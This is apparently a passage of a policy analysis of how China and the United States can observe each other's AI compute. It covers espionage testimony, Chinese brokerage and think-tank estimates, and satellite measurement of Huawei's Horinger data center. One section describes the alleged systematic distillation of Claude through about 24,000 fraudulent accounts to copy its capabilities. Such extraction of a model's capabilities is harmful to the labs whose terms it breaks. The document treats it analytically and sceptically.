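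A new Nvidia product could fill some of these gaps. Jensen Huang told the senators that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its immediate customers. It is meant to catch smugglers, but if Nvidia keeps the results, it will have a partial map of where the world's AI chips are. A foreign intelligence service would want that map as much as export control officers do. Huang expected some customers and countries to refuse the technology, so the map would not include all of their chips.

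It is less clear how much of this Alice Huang could have learned. As a Megaspeed executive, she presumably already knew her company's orders. A chief executive is unlikely to have memorized a full delivery schedule, though he would know roughly what the biggest buyers were planning. He may also have known things that interested Beijing more than chip orders. House lawmakers asked whether he had violated the terms of his security clearance, and he was close enough to the White House that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job. Advance notice of a change in American export rules might be more useful to China than an exact count of Oracle's chips, much of which would become public within a year or two.

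Some of the alleged Chinese interest in American data centers is public. OpenAI has reported that influence operations linked to China took up the case against building them. In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang discuss this alongside the local votes of November 3, when voters favored restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 contests, but they caution that the link does not prove that the campaigns influenced anyone. OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, because it needs the data centers. If its report is right, somebody in China is following the American build-out and sees local opposition as useful. They would not need inside knowledge to do this, since American newspapers cover these disputes every week.

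### Testimony to Congress

On June 25, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that China had run a "highly strategic, highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal secrets from Western countries. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that the testimony covered decades of theft, with AI as a recent target.

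Shedd listed four channels: hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. The last two are often legal. A Chinese university that writes a paper with an American one gains knowledge but may not have stolen anything, so the campaign Shedd described includes more than theft. His claim also covers the whole economy and, even if it is entirely correct, doesn't show whether any frontier lab has lost its training code.

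Some witnesses and lawmakers agreed that the United States should curb Chinese spying, but argued that broad measures against students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent would make the country less secure. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for narrowly targeted measures instead.

Simple arithmetic supports Yang. Suppose 10 of a company's 20,000 employees are spies, and a screening program flags 90% of spies and 2% of everyone else. It will flag 9 spies and about 400 innocent people. If the company treats all of them as suspects, it will lose a lot of good engineers, and some may go to work in China. Better evidence about individuals helps much more than broader screening.

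In July, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee specifically about AI. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports their view that American agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Former officials know how counterintelligence works and can speak more freely than serving ones, but their knowledge of current cases may be out of date, and the strongest evidence would probably be classified. Their testimony gives reasonable grounds for thinking that the labs are targets, but it does not establish what spies have taken.

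### The distillation warning

In September 2026, three American agencies warned in their own names that Chinese AI companies were systematically distilling American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the FBI.

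A company can distill a model without breaking into anything or obtaining the weights, because it only needs the model's answers to a large number of questions. Townsend calls this an "attack", but distillation is also an ordinary technique, which OpenAI uses on its own older models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the American labs forbid in their terms of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones in 2025, it used about 800,000 examples, and the smaller models became much better at reasoning. MiniMax's alleged total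 is about 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of it.

Even 16 million exchanges are a small amount of text. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would come to

16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens,

or less than 0.2% of the text that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can't replace pretraining, the long first stage on a huge mass of text, with a collection of that size, and still has to find the chips for it. The answers are useful later, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. They are also cheap. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, 16 billion output tokens would cost $640,000, far less than paying experts to write the same examples.

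#### What the answers reveal

Someone who queries a model millions of times learns its behavior very well, including which tasks it can do, where it fails, what it refuses and roughly when its knowledge ends. They also see some of its reasoning, though not always the raw version. The answers are better evidence of what a released model can do than a system card is, because the person asking chooses the questions.

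The answers do not show how the lab produced the model, including the number of chips, the length of the training run, the mix of data and the experiments that failed. Two labs could use quite different methods to train models that give the same answer, and a company that copied the answer would not know which method had been used. One small exception came in 2024, when researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere used queries to work out the width of the internal layers in some of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. Nobody has publicly done anything similar for training compute.

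Distillation lets a Chinese company benefit from American training without seeing it. But a company that depends on copied answers has to wait for each new American model, learns little about how to build the next one, and gets nothing from models that the labs keep for internal use.

#### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek has answered an earlier version of the accusation. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI systems. That reply concerns R1 and OpenAI, so it does not settle what DeepSeek later did with Claude.

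Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic would gain if the US government restricted its Chinese competitors. The agencies' warning makes the basic claim more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the labs told them. It is harder to judge how much the copying helped. A Chinese model that resembles Claude may have learned from Claude directly, from Claude's answers posted on the web, or from similar training data.

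If the accusation is true, this is a fairly clear case of Chinese companies both obtaining information and acting on it, since they would have collected the answers to train on them. The activity also exposed some of their plans. Anthropic reported that it noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

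### Inferring what nobody has detected

Hannas and Chang argue that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not, on its own, evidence of stolen technology. In the Nvidia case, they write, the allegations do not prove that anyone transferred secrets, that Jensen Huang acted improperly in a national security sense, or that any particular policy change is justified. They also want investigators to treat spying, evasion of export controls, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct separately, because each needs different evidence and a different remedy. Hannas co-edited a book on China's pursuit of foreign technology, so he evidently considers the threat real.

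Officials who worry about espionage tend to answer that the known cases are only part of the total. This must be true to some extent, because successful spies go unnoticed. Google, for example, was slow to notice Ding's copying. But the total depends on the share of thefts that investigators detect. Five detected thefts would mean ten in total if investigators detect half of them, and a hundred if they detect one in twenty. Nobody knows the detection rate, and measuring it would require a count of the undetected thefts.

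The two positions are compatible, since one is about a particular case and the other is about the total. A high rate of undetected spying would make it somewhat more likely that Alice Huang obtained something, but it can't show that she did. Equally, the lack of proof is reassuring only if somebody has looked properly. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a transfer is as likely as not. If an investigation would uncover a real transfer nine times in ten, and it finds nothing, the probability of a transfer falls to

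(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the investigation would uncover a transfer only one time in five, finding nothing leaves the probability at

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

If Meeks is right that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia, the government's assurances in November were closer to the second situation. The board's investigation could be closer to the first, depending on whether its lawyers can examine the phones and laptops and how much of their findings the board publishes.

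Some kinds of theft eventually leave other evidence. Stolen chip designs may turn up in a Chinese product, where an engineer can compare them with the originals, and copied answers may leave recognizable patterns in a Chinese model's output. Stolen information about American computing capacity would probably leave no such evidence. A ministry that had seen Nvidia's delivery schedule would make better forecasts but have no reason to publish them.

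## What Chinese analysts have published about American compute

The Chinese government does not publish its internal assessments of American compute, but brokerages, research institutes, an industry association and bloggers publish theirs. Their work shows the minimum that people in China know, and the state may know a good deal more. The state-owned Bank of China prints a grading scale on the cover of its research papers: one star for the public, two for circulation within the bank and three for "internal reference". *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (许, 2025), which compares American and Chinese AI, has one star. Papers with three stars may contain better evidence, or just franker conclusions from the same evidence.

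### Brokerages and company accounts

The most accurate published work is a series of routine reviews by Xiong Li of Guosen Securities, which track capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Xiong's team takes the figures from the companies' own financial reports. *美股大厂三季报资本开支&ROIC回顾* (熊, 2024) covered the third quarter of 2024, and *2025年度海外大厂CapEx和ROIC总结梳理* (熊, 2026) covered all of 2025. The May 2026 issue in the same series noted the dip in Microsoft's capex.

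These capital spending figures closely match those in American and European sources. The May charts' quarterly figures for 2025 add up to $410 billion, the same total that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) takes from the Financial Times. For the first quarter of 2026, 熊 gives $31.9 billion for Microsoft and $43.2 billion for Amazon. Techzine's *hyperscalers impress, despite sky-high AI spending* (2026) gives the same figure for Microsoft and $44.2 billion for Amazon. The 2% difference for Amazon may come from whether an analyst subtracts what the company earns by selling old equipment.

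Xiong's figures for Meta contain a small error. The text gives first-quarter capex as $19.8 billion including finance leases, up 45% from a year earlier. The chart beside it shows $19.0 billion, apparently without the leases, though its earlier figures seem to include them. The chart therefore shows growth of only 39% and overstates Meta's slowdown.

The May issue also includes details about equipment that executives had disclosed to investors. About two thirds of Microsoft's quarterly capex went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and servers made up 65% of Alphabet's. Meta was deploying more than a gigawatt of chips it had developed with Broadcom. Amazon had nearly sold out of its Trainium 3 chip, and customers had already reserved much of Trainium 4, which was still about 18 months from release.

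Guosen's analysts are less reliable when they borrow forecasts. In November 2025 the brokerage's telecoms team (国信证券, 2025) relied on a forecast by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, that the world's eight largest cloud companies would spend more than $600 billion in 2026. Five months later, four of the eight were planning to spend $725 billion between them. Wallstreetcn's *US Tech "Big Four" Set Record $725 Billion AI Spending This Year* (2026) reported this to Chinese readers within hours of the companies' results. The article also warned about rising chip prices, which reduce the amount of compute a given budget can buy. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher memory prices, according to Tom's Hardware.

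### The tenfold gap

A much gloomier account by Jinduan Research Institute circulated in China in the summer of 2025, drawing about 80,000 views within a few days. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarized and translated it in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*. Ding places it among the work of "development bloggers", who tend to have worked in the technology industry and hold nationalist views.

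Jinduan's main claim is that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent 5.36 trillion yuan on capital expenditure over five years, while seven Chinese internet companies spent 630 billion. The American companies' spending rose from six times that of the Chinese companies in 2020 to ten times in 2024. Jinduan expects the gap to reinforce itself, because data centers attract users and users make further investment worthwhile.

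The American side of the comparison is plausible. Xiong's charts give about $248 billion for the four companies in 2024, or roughly 1.8 trillion yuan, a third of Jinduan's five-year total. The Chinese side is weaker because it leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Ding and readers on WeChat pointed out. Jinduan's figures imply that Tencent spent at most 84 billion yuan in 2024. If ByteDance also spent 84 billion, the ratio of American to Chinese spending that year would fall from ten to about seven. The list also omits state-owned telecoms operators and local governments, which build data centers too.

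Jinduan claims that 78% of American companies have adopted AI and that no more than 15% of Chinese ones will. Ding traced the American figure to a McKinsey report, which also found that generative AI had made no material contribution to earnings at over 80% of companies. Ding could not confirm the Chinese figure. Jinduan also gave no source for its estimate that American models have more than a billion weekly users and Chinese ones about 70 million.

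Jinduan blames the tenfold spending gap on the Chinese companies themselves and calls American export controls an "excuse". Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments in 2024, more than twice its capex. But a company that can't legally buy the best chips has less reason to build data centers for them, and Ding grants that the excuse has some logic. The gap is good evidence of how little the Chinese companies spent, but not of how much they would have spent if they could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

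### National totals that count ordinary servers

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, compares countries by total computing speed, measured in EFLOPS (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second). Pan reports in *China sees glut of AI data centres* that CAICT put China at 246 EFLOPS in June 2024, which was 26% of the world total and second only to the United States.

Pan gives no percentage for the United States. If China is second with 26%, the American share could be between 26% and 74%, so the lead could be anything from negligible to nearly threefold. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%, a lead of five to one.

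The two estimates differ so much mainly because CAICT counts ordinary servers as well as AI chips. At the end of 2024 China had 280 EFLOPS in total, of which 90, or 32%, was AI computing, according to 环球网's *算力全球第二,数字中国建设基座更稳固* (2025). The rest was mostly computing for websites and databases, so a country can score well on this measure without being able to train a frontier model.

Even the AI share is hard to compare from year to year. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2021) put AI computing at more than 40% of the Chinese total in 2020. The share is unlikely to have fallen to 32% during an AI boom, so the definition has probably changed. Industry estimates also differ from official ones. According to 谷 (2025), the research firm IDC and Inspur, a Chinese maker of AI servers, put China's AI computing at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, eight times the official figure of 90.

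The official figure then rose almost 18-fold in a year. The National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, for the end of 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. New chips alone could not explain that increase. The new figure is for 16-bit numbers, and if the old one was for 32-bit numbers, the change of format could account for most of the rise. Nvidia's A100, for example, is 16 times as fast in its 16-bit AI mode as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

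The new figure can at least be compared with American ones. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for an H100 in the 16-bit format:

(1.59 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

This is about 8% of the 20 million worldwide at the time. A Chinese official who relied on the older share of 26% would think China was much closer to the United States in AI computing than the Chinese government's chip count implies. Pan also cites a report from the State Information Centre, another government body, which found that privately held servers were using less than 5% of their CPU capacity.

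### An industry association on the United States

The longest of these accounts is a chapter in *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告（2025年）* (2025), published by the data center committee of the China Communications Industry Association (中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会). State-owned companies, including a design institute of China Mobile, helped write the report, and the committee offers it to policymakers and company executives as a strategic reference.

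The chapter describes American policy, investment, chips, data centers and electricity in about ten pages. The committee cites Bernstein, an American investment research firm, for chip market shares, and only "public information" for the hyperscalers' capital spending. The chapter doesn't mention Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis.

The committee's spending figures were out of date when it published them in December 2025. It gives plans of $80 billion for Microsoft, $100 billion for Amazon, $75 billion for Google and $64 billion to $72 billion for Meta. These add up to at most $327 billion, a fifth less than the $410 billion the companies spent that year. Alphabet had raised its own forecast to between $91 billion and $93 billion by the end of October, according to TheStreet Pro's *Major Capital Spending Ramps Confirmed by Big Tech Holdings* (2025). Amazon's newer figure of $125 billion was available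 free in Chinese from the brokerage 西南证券 in November, a month before the committee published.

The physical details are also out of date. As an example of a large Amazon cluster, the committee cites one in Oregon with 20,000 Trainium chips. By then xAI had been running 110,000 faster chips at Colossus 2 for about two months, if Epoch AI's start date is right.

A table of chips is more misleading, because a casual reader would conclude from it that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia. It lists 16-bit speeds of 781 trillion operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100, from 2020. The committee left the speed blank for Nvidia's B200, the kind of chip in Colossus 2, although it gave the chip's memory and bandwidth. Halving the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses for Colossus 2 gives an estimated 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion, more than three times that of the Huawei chip.

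The committee also puts China at 33% of the world's computing power, but the figures it quotes imply a lower share. It cites CAICT's estimate of 1,397 EFLOPS worldwide in 2023 and an official Chinese total of 280 EFLOPS for the end of 2024. Those figures give China 20%, and the true share must have been lower because the world total grew during 2024. CAICT's figures are also inconsistent with each other. If China's 246 EFLOPS was 26% of the world total in June 2024, that total was about 946 EFLOPS, a third less than CAICT's estimate for 2023.

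### Western reports in translation

State-linked institutes also translate foreign work. The CCID think tank (赛迪智库), which is under the same ministry as CAICT, publishes a numbered series of translations. On July 28, 2025, it issued *2025年关键与新兴技术指数报告* (2025), a translation of an index that Harvard's Belfer Center had published in June. Six weeks and seven issues later, it published *2025年美国半导体产业现状* (2025), a version of the US Semiconductor Industry Association's annual report. In a note in each, the translators say they hope the work will help "relevant departments" in China. Both translations are on a commerce ministry server.

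Universities can be faster. Stanford released its 423-page AI Index on April 13, 2026, and Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) summarized it three days later. The Chinese industry association had taken its count of notable AI models in 2024, 40 American and 15 Chinese, from the previous year's edition. Stanford had taken that count from Epoch AI, an American tracker, so Chinese readers can be using Epoch AI's data without seeing its name.

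Translations can also correct errors in Chinese analysis. The association's committee claims that the United States controls more than 70% of the world's capacity for making high-end AI chips. According to the semiconductor report that CCID translated, the American share of all chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. The committee probably confused designing chips, where American companies lead, with making them, which happens mostly in Taiwan.

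### A gap, a bubble or a matter of efficiency

Chinese authors disagree about what the American lead means. Jinduan thinks Chinese internet companies are falling too far behind to recover. In December 2025, analysts at Sinolink Securities argued that American AI investment was a bubble (国金证券, 2025). Using Bloomberg data, they found that the technology giants' capex was twice as large relative to GDP as in 2000, the peak of the dot-com boom. They also pointed to shrinking cash flow, more borrowing, and companies that invest in their own customers.

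The last point has some merit. 熊 found that Alphabet's return on invested capital rose by 4.27 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 and Amazon's by 1.11. Both companies had large investment gains, including on their stakes in Anthropic, a major customer of both. Without such gains, Alphabet's net profit would have been $33.9 billion instead of $62.6 billion. CSC Financial's calculations from the autumn of 2026 also support the point about cash flow.

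The Guosen telecoms team had taken the opposite view in November 2025, expecting Nvidia's strong results to end talk of a bubble. A year later the four companies were planning to spend over 75% more than in 2025, so anyone in Beijing who had counted on an early collapse had so far been wrong. A collapse would slow the growth of American compute but leave the installed chips in place. It would perhaps also make compute cheap to rent, which could help the labs that survived.

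A more hopeful argument for China is that better algorithms reduce the compute a lab needs. IDC's *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), the joint report with Inspur, credits DeepSeek's R1 with needing only a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Both companies have published enough to check this with the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion:

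6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The ratio is about 11.5, so the claim is roughly right, though it leaves out the later training that turned the base model into R1. The choice of Llama 3 matters more, because an analyst can't make the same comparison with a closed model, and the closed labs may have been just as efficient as DeepSeek. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs with far more chips could adopt them, and DeepSeek's efficiency would then no longer offset their lead in compute.

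The industry association's committee sees electricity as an advantage for China. It ranks the United States first in overall computing competitiveness and China second, but notes that China generated 2.3 times as much power as the United States in 2024. It expects data centers to use 9% to 11% of American electricity by 2030, compared with about 5% to 6% in China, and warns of shortages in some American states. Cheap power helps a country whose chips do less work per watt, but it can't replace the chips, and the committee claims only that it makes up for the weakness "to some extent".

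The table shows what evidence the main authors used. Only Xiong worked mainly from the American companies' own accounts.

| Author | Date | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong Li, Guosen (熊) | May 2026 | Company reports and executives' remarks | American spending is still rising |
| Jinduan (in ChinAI) | Summer 2025 | Mostly unsourced figures, one from McKinsey | Chinese internet companies are becoming marginal |
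| CAICT (in Pan) | September 2024 | Its own national estimates | China is second in total computing |
| Industry association (中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会) | December 2025 | CAICT, IDC, Bernstein and unnamed public sources | The United States leads, but China has more power |
| Sinolink (国金证券) | December 2025 | Financial data from Wind and Bloomberg | American AI investment is a bubble |
| IDC and Inspur (IDC) | February 2025 | Their own market estimates and a comparison of models | Better algorithms reduce the need for compute |

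### Training methods and unreleased models

These analysts write much less about how American labs train their models. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) lists some general trends: reinforcement learning in realistic environments, models that handle text and images from the start, and a shift from collecting more data to collecting better data. It also describes a new "gigawatt-level" stage of competition in AI infrastructure. These points are reasonable, and anyone who followed the research papers and company announcements of 2025 could have made them.

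Chinese authors' figures for closed models can be little better than rumor. 中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会 puts the compute for one GPT-4 training run at 2.5 EFLOPS, which is a speed rather than a total number of operations. If it were a total, a single A100 could finish the run in a little over two hours.

The number probably comes from the leak that SemiAnalysis published in 2023. At 32% utilization, the low end of the leaked range, 25,000 A100s would run at

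25,000 × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.32 ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second,

which is 2.5 EFLOPS. Elsewhere the committee uses 25,000 A100s to estimate GPT-4's electricity consumption, again without naming SemiAnalysis. It seems that somebody in the chain of copying kept the speed of the cluster and dropped the length of the run. The committee also has GPT-4 using 100 times as much compute as its predecessor, while the leaked total is about 70 times the figure OpenAI published for GPT-3. A policymaker reading the chapter would have no way of telling that OpenAI never confirmed any of this.

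The committee also predicts, without giving a source, that GPT-5 will need five to eight times as much compute as GPT-4. This repeats an earlier conjecture. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months before the chapter came out, and had not published its training compute.

Shi Haoran's article on Claude Mythos is better informed, but it relies on information that was already public. Chinese investors learn about American chips such as Trainium 4 much earlier, because Amazon wants customers to reserve them in advance, while Anthropic has no such reason to describe its next model early.

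## What Americans can see of China in return

One of China's largest AI data centers is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and belongs to Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method that Epoch AI uses on Colossus 2 in Memphis and estimated Horinger's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. They could measure the cooling equipment about as well as at Colossus 2, but nearly all the other information they needed was harder to get.

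### Measuring Horinger

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so the researchers bought high-resolution satellite images and compared the roofs. The roofs in the North zone have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so the North zone is unlikely to hold many of them. That left four finished buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

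To tell whether a building was operating, the researchers looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored smears on the fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so only a turning fan leaves a smear. The table follows the construction record in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | First AI building complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
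| May 12, 2026 | Second building running, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Third building running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 22, 2026 (estimate) | Fourth building fitted out with servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 17, 2028 (forecast) | Fifth building running, with newer Huawei chips | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The 216 megawatts for four buildings is lower than the 286 megawatts they could cool because Epoch AI assumed that only about 76% of the racks hold equipment. It inferred the chip type from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips in the three running buildings, plus 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs alone equal about 80,000 H100s.

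Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, which lowers Horinger's computing capacity to 5.5% of Colossus 2's. Horinger's power capacity is about 14% of Colossus 2's, because Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing speed from each megawatt. An American who judged the gap by electricity alone would therefore think China is much closer than it is.

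The study is good evidence about China's biggest sites. After a broad search of the main data center regions, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one at Ulanqab and one at Wuhu. The study is much weaker evidence about the national total, because they estimate that Horinger had used 11% of the 910C chips sold, so the other 89% are elsewhere.

### What was missing

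The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The best evidence for the chips at Colossus 2 was SpaceX's prospectus. But Huawei is owned by its employees and isn't listed on any stock exchange, so it has never had to write a share prospectus.

Without a chip count, the estimate depends heavily on the 76% occupancy figure, a reported rate for the whole Horinger district rather than for Huawei's buildings. The site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei's racks were full and about 53,000 if they were half full. The researchers find their result plausible in light of sales figures that are also Epoch AI's own estimates, so this check is only partly independent.

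Epoch AI lists no permits among its sources for the site's timeline. The closest source is a local government announcement that one building had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. The announcement helped date the building, but an American air permit would also have listed the backup generators and their capacity. Satellite images also reveal less about Chinese substations than American ones, because the Chinese ones are often inside buildings that hide the equipment, according to Epoch AI.

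Missing paperwork is most damaging to forecasts of a site's growth. One report suggests that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI cannot confirm it. At Colossus 2, by contrast, permit records gave outsiders at least some warning of what would come next.

The cost estimate is the least reliable figure. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion, using the same price of $38 billion per gigawatt for every site in the world. Caixin Global reports that Moody's found lower building costs per megawatt in China, so the true cost may well be lower.

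The larger difficulty is finding Chinese sites at all. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes the low count to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's size threshold can't explain it, because the threshold is lower abroad than in the United States.

### What Chinese companies tell investors

Americans can see what listed Chinese companies spend, much as Chinese brokers can see what listed American companies spend. Caixin Global reports that Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in the quarter to June 2026. Tencent's was 52.8 billion yuan, up 176% from a year earlier, and Baidu's nearly tripled to 11.4 billion. Together the three spent about $19.5 billion, less than half of Alphabet's $44.9 billion in the same quarter.

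Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend between $140 billion and $165 billion in 2026, about a fifth of what it projects for the six largest American hyperscalers. Chinese companies also rely more on outside funding, which may make them more open over time, because investors asked for large sums tend to want details. In August, for example, Alibaba planned to sell HK$80 billion of shares to pay for its AI strategy.

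Capital spending is an even less reliable guide to the number of chips a company has bought for Chinese companies than for American ones. Alibaba, for example, may buy Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or its own, at prices it doesn't publish. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that instead combines customs records with data on domestic chip production. Smuggled chips, which an American official would most like to count, are unlikely to appear correctly in customs records.

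Huawei is surprisingly open about its future chips. It published a roadmap in 2025 and presented an accelerated version in September 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes both and estimates, from chip speed and the number produced, that Huawei's output provides roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia's. Epoch AI also used the roadmap to name the chip it expects in Horinger's fifth building, more than a year before the building is due to open.

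### What Chinese labs publish about training

The best current example of Chinese openness about a training run comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training data. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* adds from a company statement that the run used 50,000 Chinese chips. The usual rule of thumb then gives the compute for the first stage of training:

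6 × (48 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (35 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Outsiders can estimate LongCat's training compute without knowing anything about the chips. They know roughly how many chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, but their estimates of its training compute span at least an eightfold range.

The hours are less clear. Meituan's page gives "millions of accelerator-days", while an early copy gives "millions of accelerator-hours". Arithmetic can help to choose between them if the chips are Huawei's 910C, though XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* points out that this is an inference by outsiders and that neither company has confirmed it. At 30% of the chip's 16-bit speed, the run would take

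10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (7.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 12 million hours,

or about ten days on 50,000 chips. Two million accelerator-days would mean that the chips reached only about 7% of their peak speed. That would be poor, though the rule of thumb leaves out some of the extra work of training on very long documents. The hours look more likely, but the days are in the newer version.

DeepSeek's earlier reports were very open, but the company now discloses less about its hardware. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which collects developers' disclosures, lists 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. That is equivalent to running all the chips for 57 days. The infrastructure and pretraining sections of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give neither a chip count nor a chip-hour total. DeepSeek tested part of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips,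 but that doesn't show which trained the model. To investigate this, Cunningham had to use a leaked transcript, supply-chain data and engineering estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

DeepSeek still publishes its methods in detail. An American engineer can read how many layers the model has (61), how the learning rate changed during training and how much text each step covered. DeepSeek also describes its failures. Training repeatedly became unstable, and restarting from an earlier point didn't fix it. The team traced the problem to the part of the model that decides which parameters handle each token. Making those decisions with a slightly older copy of the model stopped the errors from compounding. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why this works.

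American labs keep this kind of knowledge private. DeepSeek even estimates that its best model is three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, others can add to what is known. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) documents further training of the V4 models on a large Huawei system.

How much a company discloses depends at least as much on whether the model is open-weight as on the company's country. OpenAI disclosed that training gpt-oss, its open-weight model, took 2.1 million H100-hours. In China, Alibaba released the weights of smaller models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, and ByteDance has kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. Americans can learn little more about how these closed models work than Chinese engineers can learn about Claude.

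### Are the blind spots opposite?

A common summary is that China can see American construction but not training, while Americans can see Chinese methods but not total compute. The table shows how well each country can see the other from public sources.

| What there is to know | China's view of the United States | America's view of China |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | **Good.** Quarterly reports and forecasts cover the biggest spenders (SEC filings) | **Partial.** Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu report capex, but Huawei is unlisted (Caixin Global) |
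| Sites and power | **Good.** Permits, company statements and images support each other (Epoch AI) | **Partial.** Images work once someone finds the site, but few Chinese sites are in the database (Cottier and Bye; Globaia) |
| Chips installed | **Partial.** Some sites have company counts, but prices are secret (SpaceX's and Anthropic's prospectuses) | **Poor.** Estimates depend on inferred sales and occupancy (Epoch AI) |
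| Share used for training | **Poor.** Only Anthropic's accounts give a useful hint (Anthropic's prospectus) | **Poor.** Reports describe single runs, not a company's whole use of its chips (Meituan) |
| Training methods | **Poor.** System cards give a page or less (Anthropic and OpenAI) | **Good** for open-weight models, poor for closed ones (*DeepSeek-V4*) |
| Unreleased models | **Poor.** Occasional leaks and safety disclosures (Axios) | **Poor.** Occasional leaks (Cunningham) |

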